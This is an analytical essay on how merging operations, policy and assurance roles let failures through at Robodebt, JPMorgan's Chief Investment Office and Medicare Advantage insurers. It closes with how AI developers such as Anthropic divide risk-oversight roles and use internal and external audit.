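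Human Services staff presented the proposal to Social Services in October 2014. One Social Services official who attended meetings that month later recalled finding it laughable, and another said it was so bad that it made them want to swear, but neither told Human Services this.

On 7 November, a policy official at Social Services advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation", and that the government could not defend the resulting debts before a tribunal. A departmental lawyer wrote more cautiously on 18 December that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this advice on to Human Services before Christmas. Meanwhile, Human Services staff had filled in a draft checklist stating that they had assessed the legal risk and that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence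 that they had asked any of their own department's lawyers about it.

Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took over as Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and asked Human Services for ways to protect the welfare system from fraud and error. In February 2015 he authorised further work on the scheme. By then Social Services had told Human Services that averaging income would need new legislation. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, who held the same rank at Human Services, that this was her department's "bottom line".

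The next day, Mark Withnell, a senior manager who reported to Golightly, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had the draft changed. The new version did not mention averaging and stated that the approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", but it proposed the same calculation as before.

The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, in a package of 51 social services proposals. The document ministers received mentioned neither averaging nor the legal warning. The committee met for four to six hours at a time during the six to eight weeks before each budget, and its members relied on departments to have checked the details.

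Withnell's statement doesn't fully explain why Social Services gave way. Emails show that several of its officials knew the proposal still included averaging, and they kept warning that it might need legislation until shortly before the committee met. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that they, or someone more senior, then accepted or went along with Human Services' view. Nobody obtained new legal advice or recorded why the department had changed its position.

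Later that year, the government wanted to extend the scheme to more years of income. Murray Kimber, one of the officials who had met Withnell, asked Wilson whether they should warn the minister. Wilson said no, because "the Government wants to do it." She told investigators that she still believed the scheme did not use averaging, and that it was "pretty confronting" to recognise that she hadn't taken Kimber's concerns on board.

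### The Ombudsman's investigation

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many complaints about wrong debts, and in January 2017 the Ombudsman opened an investigation. Wilson said she learned only on 15 January, the day before her first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, that Human Services was using averaging "as a last resort". She asked for legal advice.

The lawyer, Anne Pulford, was asked only whether the department could lawfully average a person's income as a last resort, when the person appeared to owe money and there was no information about when they had earned it. Pulford answered yes, but made clear that the advice was general and did not consider where the information came from or what period it covered. Pulford later recalled that a colleague had spoken of needing a legal basis for the practice. The Royal Commission found that the advice was wrong and that pressure had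 influenced it.

Social Services now had two pieces of advice that seemed to disagree. The 2014 advice was about the proposal itself, while the 2017 advice answered a question that left out the main legal difficulty, which was that Human Services no longer investigated before averaging income. A different lawyer might well have given the same answer to that question.

On 30 January, the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and asked for comments. A Human Services official who dealt with the office told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". The official said the Ombudsman's staff were short of time, so they could copy and paste suggested wording. Two days later, the official had drafted text in response to two of the recommendations.

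Jonathan Hutson, another deputy secretary at Human Services, wanted to reduce the Ombudsman's areas of concern and "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He also objected to words such as "improve" and "clarify", because they suggested that something was wrong with the system.

In their defence, Hutson and Golightly both thought the outline repeated errors from the press, and an agency should be able to correct mistakes about its own system. But suggesting how a reviewer should word a recommendation goes well beyond correcting mistakes, and is the form of role collapse in which one body drafts another's findings. The emails show what Human Services staff drafted and hoped to achieve, but not how much of their wording the Ombudsman used. It would be safer for the agency to list factual errors with evidence, and for the reviewer to write every finding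 and publish any remaining agency objections separately.

On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. Pulford thought the reply should include both the 2014 and 2017 advice, and the first draft mentioned both. The final reply on 23 February included only the 2017 advice, which was favourable. The office then asked specifically for the 2014 advice. Social Services provided it on 1 March and said that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the concerns in that advice. But the system still applied averages automatically to people who did not respond.

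The Ombudsman's staff still identified the problem in a draft report of 10 March. In an appendix, Louise Macleod, a senior official, and her legal team described exactly how the averaging worked and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission could give no reason for its removal. The Ombudsman's final report in April found that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

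According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), Human Services carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under two later versions of the scheme, so about four-fifths came after the Ombudsman's investigation began. Some of the people reviewed probably did owe money, so this is not a count of wrong debts. But an unfavourable report in April 2017 could have prevented most of the scheme's harm.

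In 2018 Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. But the scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, gave advice in September 2019. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

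### What Operation Myrtleford found

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC's inspector then found that the head of the NACC had mishandled a declared conflict of interest involving one of the six. The NACC appointed an independent reviewer to reconsider the decision, and a deputy commissioner without a conflict led the investigation that followed. A separate check with the power to re-examine the decision changed the outcome, which no check had done in 2017.

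The deputy commissioner heard 39 witnesses in private and reported in March 2026:

| Person and position at the time | Main issue | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, senior manager at Human Services | What he told Social Services about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | What the department told the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
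| Catherine Halbert, senior manager at Social Services | What the department told the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Her legal advice in 2017 and 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | The Cabinet proposal and the department's response to inquiries | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | The Cabinet proposal | No corrupt conduct |

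The National Anti-Corruption Commission makes such findings on the balance of probabilities. It concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove that Withnell or Wilson had committed a criminal offence, and referred neither to prosecutors.

Withnell disputed the finding. He told the Royal Commission that Human Services had abandoned averaging, but later told the anti-corruption investigators that it would remain only for exceptional cases, after a full manual investigation. His lawyers argued that there was too little evidence of what he had said at the meeting with Social Services, and that he was following Golightly's instructions. The deputy commissioner replied that Withnell had admitted telling the officials there would be no averaging. She also found that he must have known otherwise, because the scheme could not have paid for full investigations. Withnell had edited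 the July 2015 brief on the pilot, which described debts raised from tax data when people didn't respond, but he said he must not have noticed that part.

The deputy commissioner did not find that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet, because he might have come to share his colleagues' view that the scheme needed no new legislation. She thought Golightly's demands had probably worn him down too much to resist. Many witnesses described Golightly as a controlling manager whose staff were afraid to give her bad news, though several also thought she was honest. Golightly was not a witness, so other people supplied the accounts of her private conversations.

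Wilson accepted that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply to the Ombudsman, or told someone to remove it, but denied intending to mislead. She said Golightly had assured her in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging. Her lawyers pointed out that she had sought legal advice as soon as she learned otherwise. They also argued that she had relied on the staff who drafted the explanation of 1 March and had little time to check it. The deputy commissioner noted that Wilson had the draft for almost three hours, and found that she knew Human Services had not made the changes it described.

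The finding about Wilson's motive is less certain. The deputy commissioner inferred that Wilson feared being blamed if the Ombudsman declared the scheme invalid, reasoning partly that an official who had just discovered such a deception would have been outraged and made a written record. Wilson's lawyers reasonably objected that this was an unproven assumption about how senior officials behave. The gap between the explanation she approved and what she had learned in January is better evidence against her.

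Halbert had also worked on that explanation, but she had no first-hand knowledge of the 2015 negotiations and had to piece them together from old documents. Morrison said he had relied on the departments' advice, and the deputy commissioner accepted this. Officials confirmed that he had not told them to avoid legislation. The Royal Commission had also found that Campbell told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a written report on the scheme. When investigators asked PwC for records of such an instruction, it produced eight documents, none of which recorded the instruction.

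The National Anti-Corruption Commission's task was to decide whether anyone had acted corruptly, not whether they had done their jobs well. It cleared four people of corruption but agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration.

### Why the checks failed

Separation worked at first. Social Services did not run the scheme, and its staff found the legal flaw within a month of hearing about it. They also had influence, since Withnell would have had little need to disguise the averaging if Human Services could have ignored their objection. Social Services was well placed to provide what bank supervisors call "effective challenge".

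The bodies remained formally separate, but the separation weakened in practice as Human Services took over more of the writing. Its staff drafted the Cabinet proposal, the notes that Wilson used at her first meeting with the Ombudsman's office, and wording for the Ombudsman's report. In early 2016 they also wrote the description of the scheme that Social Services was preparing for its minister. Wilson approved it, but told investigators that she wouldn't have said she had cleared it because "it wasn't my document".

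Cabinet failed mainly because a legal warning had not reached its members. Lack of information explains the failures of Social Services and the Ombudsman less well. Several Social Services officials knew about the averaging before the Cabinet meeting, and the Ombudsman's lawyers reached the right answer nine days after receiving the false explanation.

A lack of expertise helps explain why Human Services proposed the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission described "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme, where managers relied on internal guidance and past practice. But that ignorance can't explain why the scheme survived, because lawyers elsewhere in government understood the legal problem.

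The biggest failure at Social Services was an unwillingness to act. Officials who thought the proposal absurd kept quiet, and those who kept warning about it in March 2015 eventually gave way. When Kimber raised the issue again, Wilson decided not to warn the minister. Each of these choices may have seemed minor to the person making it, especially when a budget deadline was approaching and the government seemed to want the scheme. The Ombudsman's office is harder to judge because we don't know who removed the appendix or why. The office may have backed down out of fear, or Human Services may have persuaded it.

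These failures could easily happen with AI, because none of them depended on how the calculation worked. Anyone with a year's payslips could have checked a Robodebt calculation by hand. Showing that an AI model was making a similar mistake would take more work, and a department that wanted to keep using the model would find more to dispute.

### Remedies

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent, independent legal advice before the Cabinet meeting would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without new legislation, and perhaps altogether. In its view, the most effective safeguard would be to require a formal written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to the proposal.

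This seems right, but attaching the opinion may matter more than the lawyer's independence. Social Services had a legal warning in December 2014, but the ministers who approved the scheme did not see it. The lawyer also needs to see exactly how the scheme will work. A lawyer who read only the revised proposal would not have known about the averaging, and one who was given the 2017 question might have approved it. A worked example of one person's debt would help, as would the costings, which showed there was not enough money for manual investigations.

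The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had already recommended similar measures, so the anti-corruption commission added none of its own. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

| Recommendation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Budget proposals state whether they need new legislation, include any legal advice on this, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with it | Carried out by February 2026 |
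| Government lawyers receive training on their duty to stay independent, and departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why not | Part of a group that the government had mostly carried out by February 2026 |
| Officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who gains another power to obtain information and keeps a log of communications | Carried out by February 2026 |
| A consistent legal framework covers automated decisions, and agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts | Government commitment in November 2023 to develop a framework |
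| The government considers creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Accepted, at least in principle, in November 2023 |

The statuses for February 2026 are the government's own account of its progress, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gave to the deputy commissioner. They don't cover the two recommendations on automated decisions, which are the most relevant to AI. Publishing the formula would have let any outside expert repeat the A$13,000 calculation above.

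The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also reported that the government would not follow the Royal Commission's suggestion to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents. The public may therefore not see the legal advice on a budget proposal, even though ministers now should.

Another completed reform has a department's lawyers oversee its responses to the Ombudsman's own investigations. This would have helped in 2017 only if the lawyers had the final say, because Pulford had advised sending both pieces of advice and a more senior official apparently overruled her. The Ombudsman's new log should record any wording an agency suggests, but the recommendations do not stop the Ombudsman's staff from copying that wording into a report.

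## What inquiries found at JPMorgan and US health insurers

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades whose risk the trading unit measured with its own model. Between 2019 and 2022, the insurer UnitedHealthcare more than doubled its refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay, while introducing tools to speed up its reviews. Internal documents obtained by investigators in both cases show that roles had merged, that managers wanted to save capital or money, and that decisions had started to change before the new models arrived.

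### Who built and approved JPMorgan's risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Rivals called one trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because of the size of the positions. The derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A task force of the bank's own managers had reported two months earlier.

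Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. The CIO thought that the bank's existing VaR model overstated the risk of its derivatives. The two reports describe who did what next:

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Asking for a new model | The CIO |
| Building it | An analyst in the CIO who had never built a VaR model before |
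| Running it | CIO staff, who copied figures by hand between spreadsheets |
| Approving it | The bank's Model Review Group, which was outside the CIO |
| Raising the limits it fed into | The chief executive for the whole bank's limit, and the head of the CIO for some of the CIO's own |

JPMorgan had separate validators, as US supervisors had generally expected since their 2011 guidance. The validators noticed that copying data by hand could introduce errors. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the Chief Investment Office (CIO) would automate the process, but did not check whether it had. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had hurried the review and may have made the validators more willing to overlook such flaws.

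One mistake was in a formula for price changes, which divided each change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. Halving every change makes a portfolio look much less volatile than it is. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in reported risk came from this mistake.

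At the end of January 2012, the Chief Investment Office's value-at-risk (VaR) dropped from $132 million to $66 million. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate findings, the bank's main regulator later called how the bank had put the model into use "shocking", and the bank's acting chief risk officer agreed.

### What happened when the CIO broke its limits

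In mid-January the CIO's growing positions had pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million, and managers expected the new model to lower the bank's VaR. The model did lower it, which ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything.

The CIO also broke limits that did not depend on the VaR model. By February, one group of risk measures had reached about 270% of the permitted level. Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, agreed to raise the limit and wrote, "I have no memory of this limit". Another model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, and a risk manager in the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

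Operations and policy had therefore merged in the CIO, which ran the portfolio, supplied the model that measured it and could loosen some of its own limits. It also had its own head of market risk, Peter Weiland, who is listed as a witness in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013). Assurance was separate on the organisation chart, but the validators let a known weakness through, much as the Ombudsman's office did with Robodebt.

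This arrangement came before the worst trades, but the portfolio was already growing when the bank approved the new model. Senior managers had also told the CIO to reduce the capital that regulators required the bank to hold against the derivatives. Selling the derivatives would have meant taking losses, so the traders bought offsetting positions instead, which made the portfolio larger. They might have done this under the old model too.

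David Hendler, an analyst quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil took big risks for years* (2012), thought traders might have taken on more risk because the new model appeared to allow it. That seems plausible, because under the old model the CIO would have stayed over its limit and someone senior would have had to defend each extension. The new model probably removed a restraint on a strategy the traders had already chosen.

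Outside supervision was also weak. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2014) found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had recognised risks in the CIO's trading and planned examinations that it never carried out. An outside examiner might have caught the spreadsheet error even without any change to roles at JPMorgan.

In May 2012 JPMorgan Chase returned to its old VaR model, which it called "more adequate". The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* describes concerns that the bank had not properly disclosed its risks when it changed models. By July the bank had accepted, in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), that its scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept pace with the portfolio's complexity.

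The remedies in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) went beyond fixing a spreadsheet to changing how the bank oversaw risk. The board's risk committee would get regular reports on model approvals and large breaches of limits, and the bank would need its agreement to hire or fire the chief risk officer. Internal audit would hire risk experts and examine the risk function more systematically. These changes give assurance staff a route to people above the trading unit, but they wouldn't have helped much if the validators had again approved a model before its problems were fixed.

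### Denials at three Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member. The insurer must cover at least what Medicare covers, but it often requires doctors to get its approval before treatment, a step called prior authorisation. Because the insurer's income per member is fixed, it generally keeps more money when it approves less care.

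The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It focuses on post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. A typical stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home, so replacing facility stays with home visits could save a lot of money.

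| Share of requests initially denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, long-term acute care hospitals | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |

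UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold but was still below CVS's in 2022, so the increase is more suspicious than the rate itself. Regulators could not see this increase because insurers had to report only their overall denial rates, and UnitedHealthcare's rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

### The committee that set policy and approved the tools

UnitedHealthcare formed a committee in early 2021 to decide which services needed prior authorisation. The committee also voted on new technology and was meant to ensure that the company's reviews of care were "working broadly as is intended". It therefore set the policy, approved the tools and was at least partly responsible for judging whether the whole system worked.

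In April 2021 the committee approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points a doctor or nurse to the relevant evidence in a patient's file. In tests, it had shortened each review by six to ten minutes. Members asked whether the software could introduce bias, and heard that the reviewer was still responsible for checking the evidence.

The committee also considered a model that approved some requests automatically and held the rest for people to review. Minutes from April record that initial tests led to faster handling and more denials, and attribute the extra denials to evidence missed by the original reviewers. In May, members discussed the cost of the growing number of manual reviews for Medicare Advantage and gave the model tentative approval.

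The explanation about missed evidence may be correct. If a tool finds a test result that makes a treatment unsuitable, denial is the right decision. But the tool may also have drawn reviewers' attention to reasons for denial and away from reasons for approval. The company could have checked by having doctors review a sample of the extra denials without knowing what the tool had found or what the first reviewer had decided, but the minutes don't mention such a test.

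UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing almost tripled in 2020, before the committee first met, so merging these roles doesn't by itself explain the denials. Its rate for all post-acute care also rose that year, although the steepest increases came later. The documents don't show how much the company used either tool for post-acute requests, so the tools are linked to the denials mostly by timing.

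In 2021 UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth, which another arm of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, had bought in 2020. This looks like a better explanation for the later increases in denials, but hiring naviHealth was evidently not enough on its own to raise them. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, and its denials for skilled nursing were lower in 2022 than in 2019. The comparison is rough because Humana also suspended some of its authorisation rules during the pandemic.

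In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to find denials that patients were likely to appeal. An employee described the aim as making the correct decision earlier, which would be good if it applied to every patient. But suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 requests and 100 of those patients would appeal. If it corrects only those 100, anyone who judges its decisions by appeals will miss the other 900 wrong denials.

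Hughes (2026) reports in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* that two shareholder groups accuse UnitedHealth of shutting down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. If the allegation is true, the shutdown directly reduced assurance. The allegation concerns what the company charged the government, which is a separate matter from the care it refused.

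### Cost targets without a new model

Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospital requests rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, and the investigators found no evidence that software caused the increase. In late 2021, the company held two training sessions on these requests, each attended by more than 100 reviewers, compared with seven at similar sessions in 2020. The trainers stressed the high cost of these hospitals and suggested ways to explain denials. However, the pandemic had made the 2020 rate unusually low, and the 2022 rate was only 7% higher than the 2019 rate.

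CVS had clear financial targets and several automation projects, but its denial rates changed little. In April 2021 a CVS manager had about a week to find $19.5 million of savings in Medicare for the following year. One proposal from the manager's team was a system that used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing. CVS expected the system to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but by November had raised the forecast to $77.3 million. CVS ended the programme in 2023.

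An insurer's denial rate can stay steady while the number of requests it puts through prior authorisation grows. At CVS, the number of post-acute requests subject to prior authorisation rose by 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, while membership grew by about 40%. CVS considered reducing the number of authorisations, but set the plan aside because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

CVS's tests of a model for approving inpatient admissions automatically are the clearest example of a policy choice presented as a technical one. Staff compared two settings for Medicare Advantage:

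| Setting | Approvals that CVS staff would have denied | Net financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise savings | 1.5% | Gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximise automatic approvals | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that CVS labelled these unwanted approvals "mistakes". The company did not count wrong refusals as mistakes. With that definition, a stricter setting will nearly always look more accurate. People in the policy role should decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable, but the comparison left those refusals out. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing, so the model can't explain any of the denials in the table of yearly rates.

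All three companies said that their automated systems could only approve requests and that people made the final decision to deny. The investigators accepted that this might be technically true. They sensibly recommended that Medicare's regulator collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jumped. They also recommended that insurers' own committees write rules to stop software from influencing reviewers. At UnitedHealthcare, the people who approved the tools would be writing those rules, so someone outside the committee should check whether the rules work.

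### nH Predict and the 1% target

naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. In one case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the prediction was 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 16.6-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied to an average across many patients, an employee who let one person stay five extra days would have to cut five days from other patients' stays.

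Such a target merges the roles, because naviHealth supplied the prediction, employed the people who could depart from it and judged them by how closely they followed it. But the target can't explain the rise in denials from 2019 to 2022 in the Senate data. It was for 2023, and it concerned how long patients stayed, whereas the Senate data cover whether they were admitted.

Whether nH Predict also influenced admissions is disputed. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth employee completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the Senate investigators that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. The company has also said that it uses the tool only as a guide and bases coverage on Medicare's criteria.

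The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 is the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken a leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2026). The case was still ongoing in late September 2026. Potter reports that it had survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. No court has decided whether the main allegations are true. Humana faces a similar suit.

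The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients, or two in 1,000, appealed. People who appeal probably have unusually strong cases, so the reversals are poor evidence about patients who did not appeal.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers give a better idea of how many denials could have been wrong. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about 10% of all denials were reversed. The share that were wrong could range from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 80%, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. Government inspectors who examined a sample of denials from 2019 judged that 13% met Medicare's rules and should have been approved.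 That is near the bottom of the range, but it still affects many people, and the sample predates UnitedHealthcare's increase.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna, flags claims when the treatment is not on an approved list for the diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials. According to the complaint in a California lawsuit, doctors could deny claims in batches at about one a second. Potter lists the case among those insurers were still fighting in September 2026.

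Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. The timing matters, but a patient may still have to pay a bill that the insurer should have covered. Whether the software counts as AI matters less, since Robodebt produced incorrect welfare debts simply by averaging yearly income.

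If the allegation is true, the doctor's review added little beyond a signature. Whoever wrote the list of matching diagnoses had in effect decided each claim, which merged policy with operations. The fast decisions could still have been correct, since a well-made list might be right nearly every time. Checking this would require knowing how often doctors who opened the files would have disagreed with the list. The complaint gives the speed of review but no yearly denial rates, so there is no way to tell whether denials rose after doctors began signing in batches. Cost could explain the design just as well as a failure to separate roles, because having a doctor read the file for a cheap test might cost more than the test.

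### How much inquiries can prove

Investigators of disasters rarely look at organisations that had the same structure but no disaster. Suppose that 60% of all trading units measure their own risk, and that ten units fail, six of which measured their own risk. Investigators could convincingly blame merged roles in each of those six cases, even though units that measured their own risk failed no more often than the others.

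Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the documents. The forecast of a $6.3 billion loss was almost exactly right, so the risk manager's description of it as "garbage" now looks absurd. To judge him fairly, we would need to know how many other alarming forecasts the bank had received and how many proved wrong. Similarly, an insurer's remark about "faster handle times" would sound harmless if the company had not been accused of anything.

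Who investigates also matters. Michael Cavanagh, a senior JPMorgan executive, led the bank's task force. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force called its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". A board committee did a separate review with its own lawyers and agreed with the substance of the task force's report. The board halved Dimon's pay for the year to $11.5 million. JPMorgan warned that other investigators might see the facts differently.

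Staff from both parties wrote the Senate report on JPMorgan, but only the Democratic majority's staff wrote the one on insurers. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) describes it as part of a pattern of Democratic scrutiny of the programme. Politics is unlikely to have distorted the denial rates, which come from the companies, but it could have affected which emails the staff quoted. The staff also acknowledged that managers may apply informal pressure that leaves no written record.

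Inquiries are especially good at showing how something happened and in what order. Dated emails and yearly figures are enough to show that UnitedHealthcare's denials were rising before its committee existed, and that JPMorgan's validators knew about the manual spreadsheets before they approved the model. Few outsiders could have learned either fact without an inquiry.

Humana and CVS can be partly compared with UnitedHealthcare, but they differed from it in too many ways to isolate the effect of one committee. JPMorgan could have made a better comparison from its own records. Its Model Review Group must have approved many other models, some requested, built and run by a single unit, as the CIO's was, and some not. Comparing how often each kind later needed correcting would have shown whether the CIO's model was typical.

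## How AI developers divide these roles

At Anthropic, the officer who proposes changes to the company's safety policy also approves releases under it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Outside reviewers do some of the checking, but the policy requires a full outside review only under narrow conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies promised the White House they would set up internal teams to check their safety controls and hire external auditors. The first deadlines fall on 31 December.

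AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Researchers and engineers hold the operations role, because they train, configure and run the models. People in the policy role decide whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally, and how much access its agents get. People in the assurance role check whether the tests behind those decisions were sound. The danger is similar to the one at JPMorgan, where the trading unit supplied the model that measured its own risk, because a developer that wants to sell a model also designs the tests that determine whether it may do so.

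### Schuett's proposals

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who at an AI company could fill each line of the three lines model:

| Line | Who would fill it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientific or technology officer | Build AI systems and manage their risks |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process | Supply expertise and challenge the first line |
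| Third | Internal audit, reporting to the board | Check the work of the first two |

Schuett thought companies should generally not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. Large technology companies seemed to have internal auditors, though these often neglected AI's risks to society. Research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had no internal auditors.

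A follow-up paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), argues for the third line, internal audit. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and they have a reason to play down worrying results because they want to release it. Some developers had promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate, but a pause is very expensive, so their staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could read the documents, interview staff and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret test results. The head of internal audit then tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

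Boards of AI companies may need help from an internal audit team. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett cautions that many details are not public, and that nobody can tell what such a team would have changed.

The evidence for the proposals is thin. Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. For internal audit alone, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey measured perceptions, and heads of internal audit have an interest in the result. Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. External auditors avoid some of this pressure, but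 they see a company only at one point in time, and companies may not want to show them unreleased research, so Schuett wants both internal and external audit.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, and its central documents are the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. The policy divides the work as follows:

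| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Assessing the risks and drafting the report | Anthropic's own experts |
| Approving the report and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Proposing changes to the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approving those changes | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help to choose the board |
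| Interpreting the policy and overseeing its implementation | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Receiving reports of breaches | The Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer |
| Checking that the company followed its main procedures, about once a year | A third party that Anthropic commissions |

The Responsible Scaling Officer therefore holds much of the policy role and some of the assurance role. The post may also overlap with operations, because in October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the company's chief science officer.

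Anthropic has limited the damage this could do. Employees can take a complaint to someone else, and if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. The board gets quarterly updates on all such complaints. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so the two executives would find it hard to hide a weak argument from everyone who could recognise it. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

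The yearly outside check covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without asking whether its conclusions were correct. Internal audit at US banks has the same limitation when it checks that a validation was rigorous but does not repeat it.

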